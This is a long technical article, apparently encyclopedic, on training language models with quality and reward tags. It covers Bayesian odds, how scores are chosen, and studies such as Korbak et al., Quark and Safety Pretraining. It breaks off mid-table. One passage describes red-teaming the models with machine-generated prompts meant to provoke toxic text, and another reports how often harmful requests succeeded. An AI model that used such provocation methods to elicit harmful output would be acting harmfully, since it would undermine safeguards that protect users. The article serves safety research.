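# Conditioning language models on quality and reward tags in training and in prompts

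## What a quality tag does to a language model

Conditioning on quality means placing a statement about quality in front of text to get better text from a language model. A developer scores the documents in a training set, adds each score to its document as a short label such as "high" or 4.2, and trains the model on the result. The label is called a quality tag, and the score is the tag value. Later, a user starts the prompt with a high score, and the model continues the way high-scoring documents did in the training data. Training on tagged text is called conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it from the start of a model's training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Prompts can have a similar effect on a model that never saw a tag. A sentence that presents the author as an expert may raise the quality of what follows, and buggy code in the prompt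 may lower it.

### Prediction and imitation

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ⋯. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

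A model with only this training is a base model. The assistants that the public uses have also been post-trained. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the usual order of post-training. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It is then optimised for human or AI preferences, for instance by learning to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

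The first stage of training rewards a model for matching its data, even when the data are bad. Suppose 20% of the published solutions to some kind of exercise are correct, and nothing in the text before a solution shows whether it is one of them. The best possible predictor then writes a correct solution 20% of the time, even if it has learned everything it needs to solve the exercise. A model that solved the exercise every time would predict the data less well, and further training would push it back towards 20%. Korbak (2024) concludes more generally, in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that an objective that rewards imitation conflicts with what people want from the model, since web text contains falsehoods, insults and private data.

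The quality of a language model's output usually varies between samples rather than within one, because the implied author changes from sample to sample. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a toy demonstration using an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of A-, B- and O-type authors, in which a single author writes each article in line with their own beliefs. A small recurrent network trained on 10,000 very short articles produced samples of which 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. With suitable conditioning, the network could also imitate a chosen type of author, though nobody had trained it to do so.

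The expected score of the samples is therefore a weighted average of the authors' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the best author's. *Transcendence* (2024) states this limit for a model that exactly reproduces a mixture of experts, and shows that lowering the sampling temperature can overcome it without a tag. A lower temperature concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens, which works like a majority vote among the experts. The model can then outperform every expert if the winning choice is better than the best expert's own. If 20% of the solutions are correct, this helps when the errors are spread over many different wrong answers, but when most authors make the same mistake, the model repeats it.

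### Where the model can find a sign of quality

A language model trained with tags estimates P(x | c), where c is the tag, instead of P(x). In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with a control code such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews" at the start of each sequence. Amazon reviews also carried their star rating. Given "Reviews Rating: 5.0", the model generated a customer's praise of a hair product, and given "Rating: 1.0", it generated a complaint about a flimsy case. Neither review is clearly better written than the other. The code controlled satisfaction because the stars recorded how satisfied buyers were with the product. Keskar and colleagues stress that the model learns only correlations, not whether text is true or false. A tag elicits whatever correlated with it in the training data, so it controls quality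 only if the developer picked a score that tracks quality.

A claim of quality in the prompt needs no special training. Korbak describes prompting a base model as a search for opening words after which the desired behaviour is likely under the pretraining distribution. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose careful conditioning of this kind as a general strategy for using powerful predictive models. An expert prompt, such as one attributing the next proof to a professor of mathematics, is evidence of quality only to the extent that such sentences preceded better proofs in the training text. Nobody checked those sentences, and people who announce their expertise online are not reliably right, whereas a developer can compute a tag for every document by one procedure. In a post-trained model, the prompt may also act as an instruction, so its effect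 depends on the later training as well as on the statistics of web text.

The text in the context can signal quality without any explicit statement about it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games. From a normal start, the larger model scored 69.6% against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7%.

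Part of the drop could come from unfamiliarity, since random moves lead to strange positions. The model's internal activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, although the training data never stated it, and a classifier reading those activations labeled 99.4% of the random-start games as low-skill. To separate the two explanations, Karvonen subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the model's activations during play. The score after random moves rose to 43.2%, which recovered about half of the loss without further chess training. From a normal start, the same change raised the score by only 2.7 points. Karvonen suggests this is because the average game in the data was already above the model's own level, which left little unused skill to bring out.

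### The size of the effect

Bayes' rule turns all this into a calculation. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that an output is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

posterior odds of a good output = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the tag

The prior odds are the odds that an output is good before conditioning on the tag. The likelihood ratio is the share of good outputs that carry the tag, divided by the share of bad outputs that carry it.

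In the earlier exercise, 20% of solutions are correct, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the tag "high" marks 80% of the correct solutions and 30% of the incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.67, or 40% correct, which is double the original success rate. On a much harder exercise, where only 0.1% of solutions are correct, the tag multiplies the odds by the same 2.67 but raises the success rate only to about 0.27%.

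Selection strength measures, in bits, how improbable the requested outcome is under the unconditioned model. It equals log₂(1/p), where p is the share of ordinary outputs that would earn the tag. In the first example, 20% of outputs are correct, and "high" covers 80% of those and 30% of the rest. That makes 16% + 24% = 40% of all outputs, so the selection strength is log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits. A user without conditional training could get the same distribution of outputs as an ideal tagged model by drawing from the ordinary model, scoring each output and keeping the first one rated "high". This takes 1/p draws on average, here 2.5, while the tagged model needs only one.

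The next table adds a stricter tag, which still marks 80% of the correct solutions but only 1% of the incorrect ones.

| Correct without the tag | Incorrect solutions marked "high" | All solutions marked "high" | Selection strength | Correct when asked for "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.3 bits | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 16.8% | 2.6 bits | 95% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 1.7 bits | 0.27% |
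| 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 6.5 bits | 7.4% |

A request of s bits can multiply the probability of a correct output by at most 2ˢ. Lifting a 0.1% success rate to one half therefore takes at least nine bits, and a score accurate enough for the selection to favor correct solutions. If the ordinary model never produces a correct solution, the posterior odds of one are zero whatever the tag. More bits also don't guarantee better output. The loose tag selects slightly harder on the difficult exercise than on the easy one, 1.7 bits against 1.3, but achieves far less, because nearly everything it selects is an incorrect solution that happened to earn a good mark.

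These figures assume that the model has learned the stated frequencies but not how they vary between exercises. A real model conditions on the exercise as well as the tag. Suppose neatly laid out solutions were tagged "high", and neat solutions were more often correct on easy exercises but not on hard ones. The likelihood ratio on a hard exercise would then be 1, and the tag would not change the probability of a correct solution there, whatever the average ratio over the training set. A model may also have learned the frequencies only partly, or not at all, and so respond weakly to the tag or ignore it.

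When a context contains several signs of quality, their likelihood ratios multiply if the signs are independent, but a second tag derived from the same score adds no evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence accumulates in the context of a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and recorded how often its next answer matched. In their formula, the log odds start at their prior value and grow with the number of examples N as N^(1−α), which is slower than N itself. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities. This is good support for reasoning in odds, although the formula has four fitted parameters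 and the experiments used personality and sentiment labels and did not test correctness.

The odds form also connects tags with post-training. A common method of post-training raises a reward while penalising departure from the base model, and Korbak shows that its ideal result is the base model's distribution reweighted by the reward:

P*(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward of output x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that x earns the tag "high", and β is 1, this is exactly the distribution that conditioning on "high" gives. Post-training builds the selection into the model's parameters, while a tagged model needs the tag in its prompt. Real training only approximates this distribution. Still, a model already post-trained for the same quality starts with higher prior odds of producing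 "high" output, so a tag or an expert prompt can add only the selection that post-training did not achieve.

### Where the method came from

*CTRL* put the label in front of the text in September 2019. By the end of that year, two groups had done much the same in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward for its actions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input, so the program receives a command to obtain a certain reward within a certain time. Every stretch of past behaviour, however poor, is a correct example of how to earn the reward it earned, so a record of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments.

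Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed the idea concurrently in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, and their derivation splits it into two operations. Training teaches the model what behaviour looks like at each level of reward, without favouring any level, and raising the requested reward then improves the behaviour. They reported that their method performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied the architecture behind modern language models to the same problem, predicting the next action from the desired total reward and the earlier states and actions. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the user gets the best action from this kind of system by setting the reward input to its maximum.

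## Choosing a quality score and writing it into the training data

In a game, the reward comes with the record of play. Web text carries no such number, so a developer who wants to tag it has to produce one. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a score that tracks the quality wanted.
2. Compute the score for each document, or for each sentence or line.
3. Cut the scores into tag values.
4. Write the tags into the training text.
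5. Train the model on the tagged text with the ordinary next-token objective.
6. Start the prompt with the desired tag value and sample.

Training requires no new methods. Most of the decisions are made in the first four steps, and a poor choice of score undermines every step after it.

### What to measure

A rule checker gives the most predictable kind of score. Korbak and colleagues scored Python code with pycodestyle, a program that counts departures from PEP 8, the Python style guide. The same file always gets the same score, and anyone can look up the rules behind it. But the score covers only what rules can express, so code can follow the whole style guide and still return the wrong answer.

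Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs, approximate correctness better than textual similarity to a reference solution does. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that this similarity correlates only weakly with correctness. Tests suit self-contained exercises, but much ordinary code can't run outside its own project, and most prose contains no code to run.

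For prose, developers mostly use learned scores. A classifier outputs the probability that a text belongs to some category, while a reward model outputs a number that predicts how people would rate the text. To detect toxic language, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled. Because comments are short, they split their training documents into sentences and scored each sentence. The scorer can be much smaller than the model in training, and they judge that scoring a whole corpus takes little compute compared with pretraining.

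A large language model can also grade text directly, and it can write a rubric or critique as well as a number. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to grade web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5, with a short justification for each grade. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples, scored their corpus with both the classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and gave each document the higher of the two harm scores. Using the higher score misses fewer harmful documents but causes more false alarms.

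### Popularity

Popularity is an easy score to obtain because the numbers already exist, but it depends largely on things other than how well a given file is written. Users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can give any project a star. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) found that developers do so mainly to show appreciation, to bookmark a project, or because they use it. Organisations' projects collect more stars than individuals' projects, and stars tend to arrive soon after a project's release, sometimes through promotion on social media. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) calls the star count a poor proxy for a project's quality or relevance, and notes that fewer than 5% of Java projects have ten stars or more.

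Ben Allal and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files, one of them only on files from projects with at least five stars. Filtering by stars made that model significantly worse at writing programs from a description, although earlier work had used the filter on the assumption that popular projects contain good code. Three other filters, including one based on the share of comments in a file, had only modest effects.

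The result is evidence against using stars as a quality score, but the filter also cut the data from 268 GB to 83 GB. A model trained for the same number of steps would go through each remaining file about three times as often, so repetition and lost variety may have caused some of the damage. Training on a random cut of the same size would have separated the effect of selecting by stars from the effect of having less data.

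*StarCoder* (2023) describes a larger code model that used stars as a tag. Its developers put the project name, file name and star count in front of the code, each independently with a probability of 0.2. About half of the files (0.8³ = 51%) therefore had none of the three, and the model could also work without them. A weak score does less harm in a tag than in a filter. If stars are only weakly related to quality, the likelihood ratio of a high star count is close to 1 and the tag changes little, whereas the filter has already removed two thirds of the code.

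### What a quality classifier selects

The most common quality score for web text comes from a classifier trained to distinguish a small reference set that people regard as good, such as curated question-and-answer data, from a large web crawl. A document's score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the document is to belong to the reference set. Developers normally keep the top-scoring fraction of the crawl and discard the rest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examines which documents this procedure selects.

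An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each collection gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the document's probabilities under the two collections. The ranking depends only on the ratio p_ref(x)/p_web(x). Suppose document A has a probability of 4 in the reference set and 4 in the crawl, in some small unit, and document B has 1 and 0.1. A is four times as typical of the reference set, but its ratio is 1 and its score 0.5, while B has a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. The classifier prefers B because B is rare in the crawl.

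The same thing happened with real data. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on progressively stricter selections from a web crawl, using several reference sets. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models' predictions of the reference text improved and then got worse as selection became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

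To find out why, they sorted one reference set into ten groups by the classifier's own score. As selection tightened, predictions of the top group kept improving, while predictions of the bottom group got much worse. The procedure favours the part of the reference set that looks least like the web, which happened to resemble the benchmark questions. They also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. Training on it gave 50.1% accuracy, while using it to select the top 1% of the crawl and training on that selection instead gave 53.8%. The selected data had passed a much stricter cut, so the gain doesn't show that classifier-filtered sets beat their reference sets in general.

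They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a deeper sense. If it does, a model trained on the higher-scoring text should predict even the lower-scoring text better than a model trained on the lower-scoring text does. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, the less damaged text mostly passed this test, but text selected by the classifier's score did not. They concluded that the score mainly reflects similarity of style or subject.

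Prompting with a tag based on such a score would therefore mean asking for text in a style that is common in the reference set and rare on the web. This may still improve benchmark results, as filtering does. However, the score does not measure correctness, so a false explanation written fluently in a textbook style can get the tag as easily as a true one.

### From numbers to tags

The simplest method splits scores at one threshold into two values, such as "good" and "bad". Korbak and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each score. For toxicity they set it at a probability of 0.00056, so a sentence counted as good only if it was rated almost certainly non-toxic. For personal information and code style they set it at zero, so a single detected phone number made a sentence bad, and a single style error made a line of code bad.

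The cutoff for tagging data as "good" determines the selection strength of a request for "good". Tagging half of the data gives one bit, while tagging only the best 5% gives 4.3 bits. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer examples for the model to learn what the tag means. It also lowers coverage, which is how often the requested value appears in the training data in situations like the current one.

A developer can avoid rare values by sorting the text by score and dividing it into groups of equal size. Each value then has the same number of examples, but it only ranks text within the collection, so the top fifth of a bad collection may still be bad. A raw score keeps more detail but spreads the examples over more values. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) compared writing toxicity scores into the text as bare numbers with writing them as instructions in ordinary language. A model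 can use what it already knows about the words in an instruction, but it has to learn the meaning of a special token entirely from the tagged data.

Tags can go at the start of a document, as in *CTRL*, or before each sentence or line. Korbak and colleagues found that the finer-grained tags worked substantially better. If a long forum thread contains one insult, a single tag for the whole thread either misses the insult or labels many harmless sentences as bad. Either way, it is harder for the model to learn what "bad" refers to.

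Finer placement has a side effect. The tags become part of the text that the model learns to predict:

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …) = Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | earlier tags and text) + log P(xᵢ | cᵢ, earlier tags and text)]

Here xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its tag. The first term trains the model to predict each sentence's tag before generating the sentence. Without intervention during sampling, the model would finish a good sentence, generate a "bad" tag, and continue with text to match. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of tag tokens to zero. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both tags after the opening "good". For code style, they blocked only "bad", let the model generate "good" before each new line, and removed those tags afterwards.

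A model trained only on tagged sentences can also perform poorly on untagged text. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which brought the model's predictions slightly closer to those of the much larger GPT-3 and barely increased unwanted content.

### The first broad comparison

With these choices, Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary training and with four other ways of using scores during pretraining. In every run, they trained a small model with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, which was close to the optimal amount for a model of this size according to the scaling estimates of the time.

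The alternatives handle low-scoring text differently. Filtering drops documents whose average score falls below a threshold and repeats the remaining ones until the token budget is reached. Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring sentences but lowers the probability of their tokens by adding the term log(1 − P(token)) to the objective. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β controls how much the weights differ. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the score the model predicted at that point, so a sentence gets more weight only if it scores higher than predicted from its context.

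The comparison covered three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information and violations of Python style. None of the scores measured reasoning, knowledge or whether programs were correct. The aim was to reduce these outputs without losing ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether tags can raise ability.

Conditional training greatly reduced toxicity, which was its stated aim. Each model generated 4,096 samples, which Korbak and colleagues scored with the tools they had used for the training data. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a 13-fold reduction. The score kept falling during training with no clear plateau. Because the same classifier supplied the tags and scored the samples, some of the reduction may come from toxic text that the classifier fails to detect. But a large part is probably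 real, because humans had trained the classifier for this exact purpose and the language model was far too small to find the classifier's weak spots.

A rough measure of general ability was how much less probable text sampled from GPT-3 was under each small model than under GPT-3 itself. Conditional training was the only method that no other scoring method beat on both general ability and unwanted content in any of the three tasks. Filtering was the strongest alternative. It reduced unwanted content about as much as conditional training did, and more on the code style task, but it caused the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks.

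Results on ordinary benchmarks mostly agree. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the tagged models did slightly better than the untagged baseline. Korbak and colleagues also tested how useful each model's internal representations were by training it further on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Training method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-information models |
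|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The first three rows differ by about as much as repeated runs do. Conditional training preserved what the model had learned, and filtering did too on these tests. The two weighted methods did badly on toxicity, perhaps because weighting some sentences heavily wastes much of the information in the others.

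Code was the exception. Korbak and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs that are checked with tests. They measured pass@10 and pass@100, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Every method that used the style score did worse than ordinary training, although filtering matched it at pass@100. Conditional training was no better than filtering or the two weighted methods.

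The lack of a gain is unsurprising, because the tag marks code style rather than whether a program works, but this doesn't explain the loss. Part of the loss may come from the test format. In training, the model had seen tags before nearly every line, but in this test it had to write whole programs after a single "good", with all further tags blocked. The tag may also have steered the model towards a tidy style of code that solves fewer test problems.

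Conditional training also reduced the variety of samples. The range of words across samples shrank, while repetition within each sample stayed close to that of ordinary training. Conditioning should narrow the range, since it removes some of the text that the unconditioned model would write. Korbak and colleagues found no collapse into a few stock outputs.

They then attacked the models with prompts meant to provoke unwanted text. A larger language model wrote candidate prompts, and the most effective ones became examples for the next round. The worst toxicity prompt found for the ordinary model produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst one found for the tagged model. For every method, though, the average score of the responses was still rising after ten rounds. A "good" tag at the start is one piece of evidence about the text that follows,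 and a sufficiently hostile prompt can outweigh it.

### Early and late tags

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could save effort by adding tags only late in training. They trained models without tags on the first 50% or 90% of the data and with tags on the rest. The final score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. Hostile prompts widened the difference. The fully tagged model took ten rounds of them to reach the score that a late-tagged model had after one.

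The experiment changed both when tags appeared and how many tokens were tagged. A model tagged only in the last tenth of training saw a tenth as many tagged examples as one tagged throughout. It also had to learn two new tokens partway through training, and its performance dropped for roughly the first 100 million tokens after they were introduced, almost a third of the shortest tagged run. The results support using many tags, but they don't show that a tag in the first billion tokens has more effect than the same tag in the last billion.

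Early tagging requires the developer to commit to a score before pretraining. If the score turns out to be wrong, replacing it throughout means training the model again, whereas a developer who tagged late can return to the untagged checkpoint. Retraining a large model takes much more compute than retraining a small one, which is a strong argument for testing the score on a small model first.

### Tagging a model's own samples

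Tags made from existing text can only point to qualities that the text already contains at reasonable frequency. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, took the tagged text from the model itself and renewed it as the model improved. Their method starts with an ordinary pretrained model and repeats a loop:

1. Sample continuations of a set of prompts and score each one.
2. Put the samples into a pool with all earlier ones, sort the pool by score, and cut it into groups of equal size.
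3. Give each group its own tag, and place the tag before the prompt.
4. Train on examples from all groups, with a penalty for departing from the original model.
5. Sample new continuations with the best group's tag, and return to step 2.

For a continuation y of prompt x in group k, the training objective is

log P(y | x, tag k) − β × Σₜ KL(P₀,ₜ ‖ Pₜ)

The first term is ordinary conditional training. In the second, P₀,ₜ is the original model's distribution over the token at position t, Pₜ is the current model's, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. A larger β keeps the current model's language closer to the original's but allows less improvement in the score.

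The loop makes the best tag stricter over time. With five groups, the best tag selects the top fifth of the pool, or 2.3 bits relative to the pool. New samples made with that tag join the pool and raise the cutoff for the top fifth in the next round, so the same tag eventually corresponds to outputs that were much rarer in the original model. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell from round to round in every group, including the worst.

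In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-2 on 85,000 prompts, using Google's Perspective API to score toxicity. They then tested it by sampling 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% for the original model to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On story-writing prompts from a different collection, it fell from 61% to 1.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the outputs are under a larger language model, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5 on the original kind of prompt.

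The Perspective API both supplied the training signal and scored the results, so human ratings are an important check. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no preference in the rest. On the original kind of prompt, they chose Quark and PPO equally often, at 12% each. Quark therefore seems to match PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on toxicity with a simpler training procedure, and its small lead in the automatic score may mean little.

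Lu and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. The next table gives results on their validation prompts. The last column shows the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text.

| How new samples were drawn | Groups used in training | Chance of a toxic sample in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the best tag | All | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
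| With a random tag | All | 10.9% | 12.4 | 0.80 |
| From the original model | All | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| With the best tag | Best only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Without tags | Best only | 14.6% | 14.2 | 0.73 |

Much of the drop in toxicity came from training on fresh samples generated with the best tag. Toxicity stayed at 18.3% when the model kept learning from the original model's samples. Training only on the best group, which amounts to filtering, gave even less toxic text but almost halved the variety of word pairs. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the few sequences in that group. The last row is harder to explain by conditioning alone. Removing the tag raised toxicity tenfold, even though the tag was on every training example and so carried no information about quality.

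### Tags in larger models

Google used toxicity tags in training PaLM 2, a major commercial language model released in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, its developers tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data and got good results for toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers disclose about their training data, notes that the PaLM 2 report names the Perspective API as the source of its scores but omits the threshold and the length of text scored. The report also gives too little detail on the tagging method. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer found tags practical, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment or tell how much the tags contributed.

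Maini and colleagues published a much fuller account for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a single tag at random positions in potentially unsafe documents until it made up 5% of their length, and never put it in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

A tag in front of a text teaches the model what kind of text follows, while tags scattered through unsafe text also teach it to predict the tag whenever the preceding text looks unsafe. The probability of the tag as the next token can then be used to detect harm during generation, without putting the tag in the prompt. The sampling program considers several possible next tokens, checks how probable the tag would be after each one, discards the half that make the tag most probable, and picks from the rest by ordinary likelihood.

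Maini and colleagues combined the tag with several changes to the data. They replaced moderately harmful documents with versions that explain the harm, turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and added texts about the ethics of such requests. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Since later training on harmless material can weaken refusals, they trained the models further on school mathematics and only then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

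| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and explanatory rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics texts | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The last step is large, but Maini and colleagues don't specify whether the 8% includes the special sampling procedure, so it is unclear how much comes from the tagged training data alone. They also report about 30% for a model that saw the tag only while learning to follow instructions, and infer that tags have to enter in pretraining. But that model had standard pretraining, while the model at 8% also had the rewritten documents, refusals and ethics texts, which had lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. A fair test of timing would add tags late to a model pretrained on the same improved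 data.

### Tagging or filtering

A model trained only on documents that score above a threshold learns P(x | good). A model trained on all the documents, each tagged as good or bad, learns both P(x | good) and P(x | bad), and the user selects the first by putting the good tag in the prompt. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models would produce text from the same distribution. In practice they differ because data and model size are limited and the score contains mistakes.

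Stricter filtering quickly shrinks the dataset. A five-bit filter leaves about 3% of the data, so a developer with a fixed training budget would have to repeat each remaining document 32 times as often. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the strictest of three toxicity filters kept 22% of a web corpus, or 78 million documents. Tagging documents instead of removing them lets the model learn grammar, facts and reasoning from all of them, including the ones it should not imitate. However, the model then uses part of its capacity to predict bad text, which matters more for a small model than for a large one.

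The published comparisons tend to favour tagging low-scoring text over removing it when that text contains something useful. Filtering reduced general ability on two of Korbak and colleagues' three tasks, and training on the best group alone reduced variety in Quark. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on the safest documents was more vulnerable than the one trained on raw data. They attribute this to the model having had no chance to learn how to handle unsafe requests. The clearest result in favour of filtering is on HumanEval, where it preserved pass@100 and conditional training did not.

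Filtering works better than tagging when good data are plentiful, and for text that a model can learn nothing useful from, such as garbled pages. Nait Saada and colleagues found steady benchmark gains from filtering, partly because their crawl was so large that they didn't need to repeat data even in their strictest selections. They say such filters are valuable for removing bad data at scale, and advise against trying to select a tiny perfect subset. A developer can follow that advice and still use tags by deleting the worst documents and tagging the rest.

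A filter also sets the quality threshold once, whereas a tag lets whoever writes the prompt choose it. This helps when tasks need different standards, but it also lets users request text tagged "bad". As a partial remedy for public releases, Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the learned parameters that represent the low-quality tags, so that nobody can request those tags directly.

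## How much quality tags add to mathematics and coding

The experiment by Korbak and colleagues left open whether tags can make a model better at solving problems. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and three American universities, tested this in *Introspective X Training*. They tagged text with a general quality score and used models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters, the smaller of which is 60 times the size of the model Korbak and colleagues used. They claim that untagged training can need up to 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same score, and that tagged models reach scores in mathematics and code that untagged training on the same data never reaches. Their tables support a real gain, but its size depends heavily on the starting model and the benchmark.

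### The rubric and the tags

The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B graded each document against a rubric. After reasoning about the text, it gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of five axes: writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency (the absence of padding). It then gave an overall score, without a formula for combining the five, and a critique of one or two sentences.

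Two of the published examples show what affects the score. An explanation of how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats got 5 overall. A geometry text about the statement "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" got 3. The judge found no errors in it, but marked it down for relying on common knowledge and requiring no expertise. A high score therefore means that the judge considered the text advanced and instructive as well as accurate, but no program checked the mathematics or ran the code.

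Cui and colleagues put the result in front of the document, either as a label ("[low]", "[medium-low]", "[medium]", "[medium-high]" or "[high]") or as the written critique. During pretraining, the model learned to predict the tag as well as the document. For supervised fine-tuning, they put the tag in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, and did not train the model to predict it.

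At test time, they placed a tag before every question. They also tried the same tags on the untagged baseline, and used no tag if that worked better. This is a good control because a sentence such as "Excellent, expert-level content" might help the baseline too.

### What annotation costs

A fair comparison has to count the judge's work. Cui and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

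total = 6 × N_train × T_train + 2 × N_judge × T_judge

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed. Training costs about six operations per parameter and token, because the computer runs the model forwards and then works backwards to adjust the parameters. The judge only runs forwards, which costs two. T_judge includes both the documents the judge reads and everything it writes.

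Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens and the judge writes another 1,000 while grading it. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on the document once takes 45 trillion operations. The compute needed to grade it depends on whether one counts all 30 billion of the judge's parameters or only the roughly 3 billion it uses for any one token (the "A3B" in its name).

| Judge's parameters counted | Grading cost relative to one pass of training | Relative to 16 passes |
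|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (those in use) | 27% | 1.7% |
| 30 billion (all) | 267% | 17% |

The smaller count is closer to the amount of arithmetic the judge performs. Cui and colleagues define N_judge only as the judge's size, but they say that annotating selected parts of the data takes a small fraction of the training compute. That is plausible with the smaller count. For a blend of 106 billion tokens, of which they graded 15%, the same assumptions put annotation at about 4% of the training compute.

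Developers grade the data once and can reuse the scores in repeated passes over it and in later training runs, but they have to grade the data again if they change the rubric.

### Gains early in training

Cui and colleagues trained on Dolmino, a data mix that the developers of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) built for a late phase of training. They first increased the share of material where they expected quality scores to be most informative, such as mathematics, code and scientific text, and cut ordinary web pages from 21% to 7.5%. Tagged and untagged models used the same proportions, so the comparison is fair. However, the models trained "from scratch" started from random parameters but still used this curated mix, and tags might help less in pretraining that relies mostly on web pages.

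In most runs, only two parts of the blend had tags, Crane Math and Crane Code. According to *Olmo 3*, Crane Math consists of synthetic rewrites of text that was already high-quality. The tags therefore separated better text from worse within good material.

The next table gives results for the 7.5-billion-parameter model, first when trained from scratch and then when training continued from a checkpoint already trained on 95 billion tokens. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. MBPP, like HumanEval, tests the writing of short programs, and the other four benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

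| Test | From scratch, untagged | From scratch, Crane tagged | Continued, untagged | Continued, Crane tagged | Continued, all tagged |
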